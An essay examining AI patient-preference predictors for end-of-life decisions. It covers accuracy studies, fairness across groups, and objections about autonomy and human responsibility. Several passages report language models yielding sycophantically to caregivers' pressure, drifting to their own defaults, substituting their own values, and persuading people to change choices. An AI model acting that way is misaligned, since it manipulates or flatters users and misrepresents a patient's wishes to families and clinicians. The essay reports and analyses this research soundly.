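*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, presented the first machine-learning patient preference predictor (PPP). The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answer more accurately than the participants' partners did.

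The best accuracy was 70.6%. The researchers measured it by cross-validation, fitting a model to four-fifths of the people, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. This guards against rewarding a model that has only memorised its data. The result is slightly higher than the 68% earlier studies found for surrogates, but those studies asked different questions, so the comparison with the partners is more informative.

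Always guessing that a person wanted resuscitation would have been nearly as accurate as using the best model. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey and estimated that 65.2% of older adults wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811 people, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model improved on that by about five percentage points, a real but small gain for a method meant to capture differences between individuals.

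The accuracy figure also conceals which mistakes the model makes. Take 1,000 people, of whom 652 want resuscitation and 348 don't. Always guessing "yes" is right 652 times, and the model is right 706 times. If it correctly identifies *x* of the people who would refuse, and wrongly predicts refusal for *y* of those who want resuscitation, then

652 − *y* + *x* = 706, so *x* − *y* = 54.

The model might identify 54 refusers and make no new mistakes. It might equally identify 200 refusers and predict refusal for 146 people who wanted doctors to save them. A hospital would need to know which, because in the second case a doctor who acted on the predictions would let many more people die against their wishes.

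### Predicting from the patient's own words

The P4 is meant to capture what a group average misses. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might show that most young women like her would not want it, while a P4 might predict from what she had written and done that she would.

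It would do this by fine-tuning a large language model, which means taking a model already trained on a vast body of general text and training it further on a small, specialised collection. For S, the collection might include her emails, blog posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires, or what her relatives say about her. Engineers could give the more relevant material extra weight by passing it through the model more times, so that a conversation with her doctor counted for more than her shopping history. Doctors or relatives could then question the model about the decision. Earp and colleagues want it to predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she would feel about each.

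A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) has two likely advantages over a patient preference predictor (PPP). Its predictions don't depend on the patient resembling other people of the same age and background, and it can address situations that no survey covered. However, both advantages depend on the patient's writing revealing the preference. Someone can write thousands of emails without mentioning a ventilator, and the model must then infer an answer from how she wrote about her job or her grandmother.

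In 2024 the evidence for the P4 was indirect. Language models could predict film ratings and some survey answers, but Earp and colleagues acknowledged that life-or-death decisions were a considerable leap from these. In April 2026, they wrote that they had still not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They called the Swiss project a preliminary "P4-like" success, and noted the irony that its developers included Starke and Jox, who had doubted that a P4 could soon overcome the technical problems. But the Swiss models don't test the P4's central idea, because even the personalized version learned from other people's answers which characteristics go with wanting resuscitation. It is a better-informed PPP, and it shows little about what a language model could learn from S's emails.

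A closer test of the method comes from outside medicine. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 people over 500 questions and used the answers to build AI copies of them. Across 17 tasks, the copies predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%. That was 87.7% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones, which implies that people repeated their answers only about 82% of the time. No predictor can do much better than people's own consistency, so 71.7% is more impressive than it looks. But accuracy barely changed across more than a dozen variations in models, formats and prompts.

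Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several respects. Each of 50 patients answered 48 questions about cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost to the patient. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was given some of a patient's choices and predicted the others correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, appears to describe the same research.

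GPT-4 was only 53% accurate when given 5 sample questions, hardly better than a coin flip. Its accuracy rose to 64% with 10 questions, and adding more brought little further improvement. It was also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously, though relatives presumably need the least help in those cases.

The researchers generated these synthetic patients' choices from data on real patients, which limits what the result shows about predicting individuals. If the generated patients all value survival and cost in much the same way, a program can score well by learning what a typical patient wants. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the earlier accuracy of about 70% to homogeneous preference data. They say it remained unclear whether language models could predict choices when individuals' preferences differ, which is the situation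 the P4 is meant for.

### Questioning the patient in advance

P4-DT asks the person directly about a range of medical dilemmas, which their old emails may not mention. The medical school of the National University of Singapore is developing a P4 of this kind, described in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. The person works through structured scenarios, and the system identifies what matters to them, such as living longer, staying comfortable, remaining independent or not burdening others, and records how these priorities change with the circumstances. For example, a man might accept months of pain to see a grandchild born, but not to gain the same months in a nursing home. The system then applies the priorities to a new case, suggests a treatment, and shows which values led to the suggestion and where they conflict.

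NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size. The agreement may not show that the prototype predicted participants' choices. If they saw its suggestion and reasons before answering, some may have been persuaded.

Thiha and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison in August, with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. P4-DT predicted the patients' choices with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for unaided surrogates and 61.7% for surrogates who saw P4-DT's output.

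These figures are very rough because they come from only 12 pairs. They are consistent with 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, or five questions per pair. If all 60 answers were independent, standard 95% intervals would be about 70% to 89% for the model and 42% to 67% for the unaided surrogates. The intervals don't overlap, so the model probably predicted better than these relatives. But answers from the same person are not independent, because a patient with unusual views may be hard to predict every time, so the true uncertainty is larger. Twelve families are also too few to represent patients in general.

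The surrogates' accuracy of 55.0% is also well below the 68% found in earlier studies. The dilemmas may have been unusually hard, or these relatives unusually poor at predicting, and in either case the model's lead of 27 percentage points could be smaller elsewhere. The model also had the patient's own answers to other dilemmas, which relatives ordinarily lack. Relatives who read those answers might predict better too, so part of the model's lead may come from asking patients more questions while they can still answer.

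The third figure is the least certain of all. The improvement from 55.0% to 61.7% amounts to about four answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. Still, if the figure is roughly right, surrogates gained little from advice that was much better than their own guesses. Suppose each question had two possible answers, and surrogates switched to the model's answer in a share *s* of the cases where they disagreed with it, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy would be

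55.0% + *s* × (81.7% − 55.0%).

To reach 61.7%, *s* has to be about a quarter. They would have kept their own answer in the other three-quarters of disagreements.

The relatives ended up far less accurate than the model, so on balance overruling it made things worse. If they had been using information the model lacked to correct its errors, they should have ended up more accurate than the model. Of Rid and Wendler's options, a prediction that only informs the discussion may lose most of its benefit if relatives object as readily as they did here, and so may a weak default. A strong default would preserve more of the accuracy, but the surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* wanted to decide for themselves how to use a predictor.

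People could instead check the predictions before anyone needs them. Ballantyne and Style suggest having a P4 draft an advance directive for the person to approve or correct, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. The person can catch the model's mistakes more reliably than a relative could later. But people would still have to consider the questions, and many already avoid writing directives.

### What counts as the right answer

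Like the studies of relatives, all these medical studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what someone said, or what a simulated patient would say, about an imagined illness. Earp and colleagues explain that asking patients after they recover would not fully solve this problem, because the illness may have changed what they want. They suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would bring the test closer to a real decision.

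People's answers to hypothetical questions can also rest on factual mistakes. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds survive resuscitation outside a hospital. When participants in a 2023 study by Meier and colleagues estimated the chance, only 9.3% chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, education, health and other factors. This doesn't prove that knowing the odds led them to refuse, but in several earlier studies most people declined resuscitation once health workers had explained the odds. The Swiss study's question about resuscitation also didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care, so some people may have said yes because they feared being abandoned.

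A model that accurately reproduces these answers will also reproduce the misunderstanding behind them. Suppose a man says yes to resuscitation because he thinks it usually works, as it does on television. His wife predicts no because she knows he would refuse if he understood the odds. The study would count the model's prediction of yes as correct and hers as wrong. Yet her answer may well be the better substituted judgment, because the real odds are part of the circumstances in which he would be deciding. For this reason, Rid and Wendler wanted their survey to inform respondents and counter common psychological biases, but researchers who train a model on an existing survey have to use its answers as they are.

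Even well-informed preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If 30% of people changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, a program that perfectly reproduced everyone's old answers would be right only 70% of the time. A relative who visited every week might notice the change, but a model trained on old emails could not. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls this the "frozen self" error and recommends dating each piece of evidence and updating it as the illness progresses, although updates help only while the patient can still provide them.

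Survey respondents may also differ from intensive care patients. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* warns that the Swiss survey may under-represent nursing-home residents and people in very poor health, who are among those most likely to need a predictor. Rid and Wendler also worry that people who refuse to think or talk about death may be hard to recruit. These people are also less likely to have left instructions, so a PPP would have the least data on the patients for whom doctors most needed it.

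### Errors that fall on minorities

A model can have a good overall score and still predict very poorly for a small group. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a larger group in which 70% would refuse resuscitation, and 100 belong to a smaller group in which only 30% would. One simple model predicts refusal for everyone, while another takes each patient's group into account.

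| Model's prediction | Right in larger group | Right in smaller group | Right overall | Patients who want resuscitation but whom the model predicts would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refuses | 70% | 30% | 66% | 270 in larger group, 70 in smaller |
| Only the larger group refuses | 70% | 70% | 70% | 270 in larger group, none in smaller |

The first model is right for 66% of patients overall, close to what relatives achieve, but it is wrong about most of the smaller group. Adding group membership more than doubles the accuracy for that group but raises the overall score by only four points, so a developer who looked only at the overall score might leave it out.

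The second model is equally accurate for both groups but still isn't clearly fair. Among patients who want resuscitation, it is right about everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger. It therefore completely fails equalized odds, a fairness standard from computer science that requires a model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. It also fails demographic parity, which requires it to predict refusal equally often in both groups. Meeting that standard would make it ignore a real difference in what the groups want.

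Ahmad applies these standards to do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt to restart a patient's heart. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have one. Ahmad attributes the difference to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A model trained on hospital records would learn the difference but not its cause. If a Black patient declined an order because she distrusted the hospital, the model might treat her distrust as a wish for every possible treatment. Equalizing the rates would be just as crude, because it would override patients who do want more treatment.

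Ahmad also argues that mistakes in the two directions are not equally serious. Doctors and relatives can still review a decision to keep treating, but they can't reverse a death. The paper therefore recommends penalising a model more heavily for wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse. If that error is *w* times as bad as the opposite one, and the model estimates a probability *q* that the patient would refuse, it should recommend the order only if *q* is greater than

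*w* / (1 + *w*).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful do-not-resuscitate order is four times as bad as an unwanted resuscitation, the threshold rises to 80%, and nobody in the imaginary example would receive an order. All 340 patients who wanted resuscitation would get it, but so would the 660 who didn't. Someone who dreads surviving with severe brain damage might not accept that result. The choice of *w* is a moral judgment about patients in general, and it can override an individual patient's view of which mistake is worse.

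Models built on an individual's own data could depend less on group averages, and Ahmad expects them to do much better. But medical records often document the preferences of marginalized patients poorly. A retired professor with decades of emails and a regular doctor would give a P4 far more data than a cleaner who rarely writes anything and goes to the emergency room when she is ill. Ahmad's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so the size of the problem is unknown. Developers could at least publish accuracy and both kinds of error for each group, which would expose a model like the first one in the table.

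### The model's own leanings

A patient preference predictor (PPP) fitted to a survey has no preferences of its own about ventilators, so it cannot project them onto the patient as a relative does. When it has little information about a patient, it predicts that they would want what most respondents wanted. A language model, by contrast, is inclined by its training towards some recommendations before it has any information about the patient.

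In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured such inclinations in four language models, which newer versions have since overtaken. Each model received two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, with 13 different endings. One ending said that the patient had stated no preferences. In the other 12, the patient stated a preference, such as quality of life over length of life. The models recommended a course of action and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

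When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations at 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, the average shift ranged from about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. These shifts are between 13% and 27% of the largest possible shift on Basu's own index, although the paper also describes them as 3% to 7%. Where the preference implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1 always shifted that way, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 62.5% of the time. Yet every model acknowledged the patient's values in every answer, so a relative reading those answers could not tell how much those values had affected the recommendation.

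The small shifts are hard to interpret. Some medical advice should stay the same whatever the patient values, and no clinicians judged how much these recommendations should have changed. There were only two cases. The models also scored themselves, so part of the difference between 3.5 and 2.0 could come from how each model uses the scale. Gemini 3 Pro's 62.5% is ambiguous too, because Basu's measure counts a rating as a failure whether it stayed the same or moved the wrong way. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning didn't help, and slightly reduced its average shift.

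*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models favoured distributing resources equally over benefiting the individual patient. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and the study didn't compare the models' answers with human judgments, so it doesn't show that the models were wrong. But a surrogate isn't supposed to ration care. If the patient would have wanted an expensive drug, a model that withholds it to be fair to others has replaced the patient's values with its own.

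A P4 would have to suppress such leanings while it imitated the patient, possibly over a long conversation. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites research on simulated political debates in which models playing assigned characters drifted back towards their default positions. A P4 might do the same, and the risk seems greatest when it has little information about the patient. Researchers could check for this by asking the model the same questions with and without the patient's data. If the answers hardly changed, the predictions would mostly reflect the model's defaults.

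Relatives could also bring their own preferences back into the prediction by talking to the model. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with or flatter the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested this in medical conversations. By the fifth turn, models had switched their advice in 44.7% of conversations with a caregiver who preferred a worse option, compared with 15.2% when the caregiver was neutral. The figures for patients speaking for themselves were almost the same. A son who keeps telling a P4 that his mother would never give up might therefore shift its prediction toward his view, and then cite it as independent support. Recording the prediction before any relative speaks to the model would prevent this.

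A hospital could still choose a model that tends to recommend what suits the hospital. Rid and Wendler feared that managers might manipulate a PPP to save money or free a bed, and present the result as the patient's wish. With language models, managers might not need to manipulate anything, since the available models may already differ in how much treatment they recommend. Rid and Wendler wanted an independent nonprofit to run the predictor, with a public version where anyone could enter their details and see what it would predict for them. People could then check the prediction while they were still able to object.

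## Whether an accurate prediction gives a machine the authority to decide

An independent nonprofit might remove the hospital's influence over a predictor, and better data might remove most of its errors. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Even if the predictor were right about nearly every patient and nobody gained from its predictions, it would answer only the counterfactual question and do nothing to establish the normative claim.

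In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, a language model that predicts a patient's choice from personal records. Philosophers and doctors have argued since then about whether an accurate prediction gives a machine the authority to decide. The proposal drew fifteen responses in a single journal, and in 2026 Earp and colleagues answered every published critic they knew of.

### A prediction is not a choice

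Annoni argues in *It is not about autonomy* (2024) that respecting patients' autonomy involves more than giving them the treatments they prefer. Similarly, a pollster might know exactly how a woman would have voted, but the forecast isn't her vote, and no official may use it to fill in her ballot.

Buchanan and Brock made a similar point about advance directives, and Funer and Hempeler apply it to predictors. Buchanan and Brock called a directive "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one exercises her right to decide, much as someone does by making a will. Indirect evidence of her preferences carries less moral weight than a signed directive.

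Annoni supports this view with an argument about placebos, which *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes and rejects. Annoni argues that if acting on a patient's presumed values respects her autonomy while she is unconscious, it should also do so while she is awake. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo if it was reasonable to assume she would approve. But that would plainly violate her autonomy, so acting on her presumed values cannot be enough to respect it.

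Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. While the patient can choose, her choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines it. When she can't, doctors should look for other expressions of her autonomy, first in an advance directive and then in her general values. On this view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and following her values shows more of it than following other people's opinion of her best interests. They add that if respecting autonomy always required explicit, specific consent, doctors would violate it whenever they treated an unconscious emergency patient.

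This answers the placebo case, but the emergency example is less convincing. Doctors may be right to treat an unconscious stranger simply because treatment is good for him, whether or not it respects his autonomy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, reports that Annoni was not persuaded either. Annoni maintains that respecting autonomy requires preferences the patient directly expressed through a specific act of self-determination.

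In 2022, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the older patient preference predictor (PPP) against related criticisms. Critics had said that a good procedure should recognise the patient's freedom to choose and use evidence the patient would have considered relevant. Jardas and colleagues argued that these demands give no reason to reject a predictor.

Patients may still care how others decide for them. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* distinguishes a patient's wish not to be resuscitated from the higher-order complaint that someone decided for reasons the patient doesn't endorse. A religious woman might agree that doctors should stop treatment but be appalled that they relied on her age and postcode. However, a son can also guess his mother's wishes correctly for reasons she would reject. If she cares how the decision is made, a surrogate can treat that as another preference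 to respect.

Annoni's objection therefore doesn't favour relatives over a program. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, makes this point about doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty. They consider a predictor futile because it doesn't help the patient form a decision, but a human surrogate doesn't either. Annoni thinks other goods could justify a P4, such as honouring the patient's unique identity or easing the burden on surrogates.

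The objection does limit what a prediction can override. A man's directive might refuse dialysis, while an accurate model gives a 90% chance that he would accept it now. Doctors should still follow the directive unless they have good reason to think he didn't mean it for this situation. The prediction might outweigh the directive if the directive were only evidence of what he wants, but he was also exercising his right to decide when he wrote it.

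A patient can also choose to give a machine authority. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional, but would presume in favour of using it if the patient had wanted that. A woman who tells her doctor to follow the program and ignore her brothers has done the kind of thing Annoni finds missing. She has approved a method without approving the particular decision, as people do when they appoint a cousin as their proxy. The program's authority would then come from her instruction, and could hold even if the program were no more accurate than her brothers.

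### Reading the records instead of predicting from them

Marchegiani objects to how a P4 uses evidence. She holds that its output should be close to what the patient would have chosen and based on the patient's own expressed values. The second requirement is supposed to make a P4 more respectful than a PPP. She argues that if a patient's records show the relevant preference, people can read them, and a P4 is unnecessary. If the records don't show it, the P4 relies on patterns from its general training. It then does much the same thing as a PPP, although its output appears to reflect the individual's own values.

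Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse. But the original conversation is more informative, because it shows when she wrote the message, to whom, and how seriously. In a second version, she had written nothing relevant, and the P4's prediction is just as confident.

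Marchegiani considers a third version the most realistic. Alice has spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support is a sin. She recently told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view at home because she fears her family's judgment. A model that learns from word patterns would probably reproduce the view that appears most often, even if Alice no longer holds it.

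Other critics had already warned that a P4 might rely on its general training. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the personal material affects the model and experiments can show how well that works. This is a reasonable reply about accuracy, and Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. But a P4 that predicted correctly from population patterns would still fail her second requirement.

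The dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks, because a lot of evidence falls between a plain statement and nothing at all. Alice might never have mentioned life support but have written about refusing painkillers after an operation, about her grandmother's last year and about what climbing meant to her. Suppose her records contain eight such clues, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. If the odds were even to begin with and the clues were independent, the odds that she would refuse would be

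1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1,

or a probability of about 96%. Someone reading the eight passages might dismiss each of them as too weak to matter. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and nobody has shown that a P4 can combine them well. Still, prediction could be useful even when there is something to read.

The figure of 1.5 would also have to come from knowledge of other people, as would a sister's sense of what remarks like Alice's usually mean. Evidence about one person supports a conclusion only when combined with some generalisation, so it is hard to separate individual evidence from population patterns as sharply as Marchegiani does.

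Her alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, which finds what the patient wrote and leaves people to interpret it. The program would divide Alice's records into short passages, keeping the date and source of each. It would then convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clinician would enter the medical question, and a language model would turn it into two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its opposite. The program would find the passages closest in meaning to each statement and show them word for word, in two lists with links to the originals.

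A machine that retrieves a patient's past statements is much easier to check than one that predicts what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 justifying a prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man named John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Somebody would have to find the email to verify that reason, and a retriever already does this.

Retrieval still involves some interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as evidence against life support, and an email telling a new colleague that faith is a big part of who she is appears as evidence for it. Both inferences are doubtful, because people register as donors to help others after they die, and religious people disagree about ventilators. But the family can at least see these items and discount them.

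The bigger worry is that the retriever leaves relatives to interpret the evidence, and their errors were the reason for wanting a predictor. Without lying, a sister who can't face losing Alice could point to a Facebook comment about the horror of pulling the plug while there is hope, and a brother who stands to inherit could point to an email about not wanting to live on machines. A clear and recent statement in the records would limit what relatives can plausibly claim, and would give a hospital something to check if it suspected a son of inventing his father's wishes. But mixed records limit relatives very little, and may even supply quotations that support relatives who mistake their own wishes for the patient's.

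Marchegiani regards this room for interpretation as a strength, since a single answer would hide a real conflict in the evidence. Earp and colleagues see an advantage in a single answer, because a relative who disagrees with a P4 has to explain why, and the explanation may reveal money worries, emotional needs or the relative's own values. A relative who emphasises the more convenient of two lists has less to explain. Retrieval is therefore better than prediction for checking the machine but worse for checking the family.

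A hospital could get some of both advantages by asking someone with no stake to interpret the passages before the family sees them. Marchegiani already suggests an impartial reviewer, though to protect privacy, because word-for-word messages could expose an affair or a friend's secrets. The same reviewer could write down a provisional conclusion, and relatives who disagreed would have to explain why.

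### Predicting text and predicting choices

Marchegiani draws on Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, which argues that predicting text is a different task from predicting what a patient wants. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Earp and colleagues reasoned that because these models are built for prediction, good enough data should let them predict medical preferences too. Sharadin replies that climate models are also built for prediction, but no amount of data would let one predict medical preferences.

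The comparison with weather shows that Earp and colleagues drew their conclusion too quickly. But people express their preferences in words, so text is much more closely related to preferences than weather is. A model that could accurately continue a man's side of a frank conversation about ventilators would have predicted what he would say about them, but he might still choose something else. For example, a model could predict Alice's messages to her family perfectly and still be wrong about what she wanted.

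Earp and colleagues' best evidence comes from research that simulated 1,052 people based on interviews with them. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time. Marchegiani also points out that the researchers gave the models the interview transcripts to consult, whereas a P4 would be trained further on a person's records. The research therefore offers more support for interviewing people about their medical values than for training a model on their old emails.

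Scholars also disagree about what a P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues, in their reply to another critic, Schwan, say that it should identify the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. This is sensible, but it makes accuracy harder to define. Researchers can compare a prediction with a stated choice, but not with the choice a patient would have made without her fears. Somebody also has to decide which fears to ignore, and if that is the developer, the developer's values may replace the patient's.

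Sharadin's other technical worry is that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. In one study, models were more likely to give inaccurate information to users who seemed uneducated. Two daughters asking the same P4 about their father might therefore get different answers because one writes less well. Earp and colleagues reply that human judgment is also sensitive to wording, and suggest offering users only questions that developers have tested thoroughly. A fixed set of questions would deal with most of the problem.

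If tests showed that a P4 was accurate, these technical worries would no longer matter much, but Sharadin's moral objection would remain. A system that developers reward only for accurate predictions can succeed by learning people's preferences or by making those preferences easier to predict. It can't change the preferences of an unconscious patient, but it could influence those of people who use it to plan ahead.

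In a small experiment, people did change their minds after hearing from an AI agent. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had personal or family experience of serious illness. Participants trained an agent, based on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, to decide about resuscitation on their behalf. They listed the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each scenario, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their feedback shaped the agent's next recommendation.

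Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, which is apparently the figure NUS Medicine quotes for its early prototype. But in nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It matched participants' original choices 56 times, or about 75%. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the original choices.

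The agent contradicted participants 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant ended up siding with it. Sim and colleagues suggest that its detailed reasoning prompted participants to reflect. That may be right, since people also change their minds after talking to a good doctor. But the participants may equally have deferred to a fluent explanation. A developer who measured success by agreement would have counted all nine cases as successes either way.

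### Whether a person has to own the decision

Some critics would object to a machine's decision however accurate it was. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that in some cases a decision by a non-human entity would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed with it. Her main examples are doctors and judges, who already have duties to the particular people they decide about.

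Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. When a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, she thinks this respect requires that the person who makes the decision and communicates it appreciate what it means for the affected person's life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view AI cannot bear it, because it lacks self-consciousness, human embodiment and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A doctor who merely passes on an AI's correct output therefore fails to give the patient something they are owed.

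She also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. A judge who has to impose a sentence must keep asking whether the law behind it is just. If people hand over such decisions, they may lose the habit of asking and, eventually, their sense of responsibility for their society.

Susienka doesn't discuss family surrogates, but they are a good test of her argument. A man might agree, between two phone calls and without asking about the prognosis, to turn off his brother's ventilator. Although a human decided, the patient received no more recognition than a program would have given him. Susienka could accept that conclusion, since she requires the decider to take the decision seriously.

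A devoted daughter is a harder case for her view. The daughter sits beside her father for weeks, understands what is at stake, and keeps him on a ventilator because she can't bear to lose him, though he would have refused it. She has borne the moral weight of the decision as fully as anyone could, and he has spent months in a condition he dreaded. An accurate program would have spared him that. It is hard to see how her anguish makes up for those months, especially since respecting his dignity must include some respect for how he wanted to die.

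People therefore owe each other recognition, but other things sometimes matter more. Recognition might justify accepting a slightly less accurate human decision, but probably not a much worse one. Susienka accepts that society might decide AI is the best option in some settings, and she wouldn't stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance because they had suffered biased treatment. Her right to a human decision thus seems to be one that people can waive, though an unconscious patient who never considered the matter has not waived it.

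Her view also permits a lot of help from machines. She requires a human to endorse the judgment for this particular patient, aware of what it means. A doctor who examined a P4's prediction and the evidence for it could meet that requirement. However, Susienka doubts that a signature alone would be enough. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control.

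Participants in the Singapore workshops had mixed views about this. Several valued the agent's neutrality. One man thought an AI should be unbiased and leave emotion out. A woman said wishes she had recorded while clear-minded should prevail over her family's feelings. Another suggested to a widowed mother that the agent could act as an independent assessor, so the decision wouldn't fall on her children. A fourth participant would have trusted the agent over a doctor, and sometimes over relatives who wanted her to live no matter what.

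Others wanted a human to be responsible for the result. One man said he could trust only the doctor. A woman who trusted the agent because she had trained it still wanted another person to witness the process. A man who had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios said a bot could not make such a painful decision. He also said his trust would depend on who owned the bot and what conflicts of interest they had.

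These preferences are compatible, since the man who wanted an unemotional AI also wanted a person to make the final decision after hearing its suggestion. With only 15 volunteers, the study can't show how common any of these views are. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that describing the agent as personalised may have increased people's trust in it. But six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them, and for people in that position the alternative to a machine may be a stranger.

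### Advice that clinicians feel bound to follow

Keeping a human in charge achieves little if that person feels unable to disagree with the machine. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in intensive care whose children doubt that dialysis would help her. They have watched her quality of life decline, but her social media posts stayed cheerful, and a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) predicts that she would want the treatment. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that doctors would feel morally or even legally bound by the prediction, because courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests. They also think that a family facing a painful choice might find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist. The pressure to defer grows as predictors improve,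 because it is harder to justify ignoring a more accurate prediction.

Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 should be optional, that families should receive counselling about it, and that hospital policy should keep humans responsible for the decision. They add that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons, and that those who don't want to argue with a program could decline to consider its output. An anonymous reviewer of their paper warned that families might feel obliged to use even a voluntary tool. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small trials to measure the pressure to defer.

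The existing evidence is mixed on whether people defer too little or too much to predictions. In the small comparison involving P4-DT, relatives seem to have kept their own answers in about three-quarters of disagreements, so they deferred too little. But they were not clinicians who might have to defend a decision in court. Susienka reports that courts have frequently used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, on its own, although its developers did not intend this. Doctors may behave more like judges than like relatives, because they too may have to justify departing from an official score to their institutions.

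How far a prediction could legally bind doctors depends on the country. Sim and colleagues explain that doctors in Singapore must consider the patient's best interests when deciding about resuscitation, and don't have to follow even the patient's advance care plan. A prediction could hardly bind them more than that plan does. Doctors at an American hospital that ranks substituted judgment above best interests would have more reason to feel bound by a prediction.

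Letting families ignore the output protects honest relatives from pressure, but it also lets an heir who expects an unwelcome answer avoid a check on his motives, a drawback that Earp and colleagues don't discuss. It would be better for patients to decide in advance whether to use a P4. If they haven't, the hospital could follow the same rule for every family.

### Evidence, default or final decision

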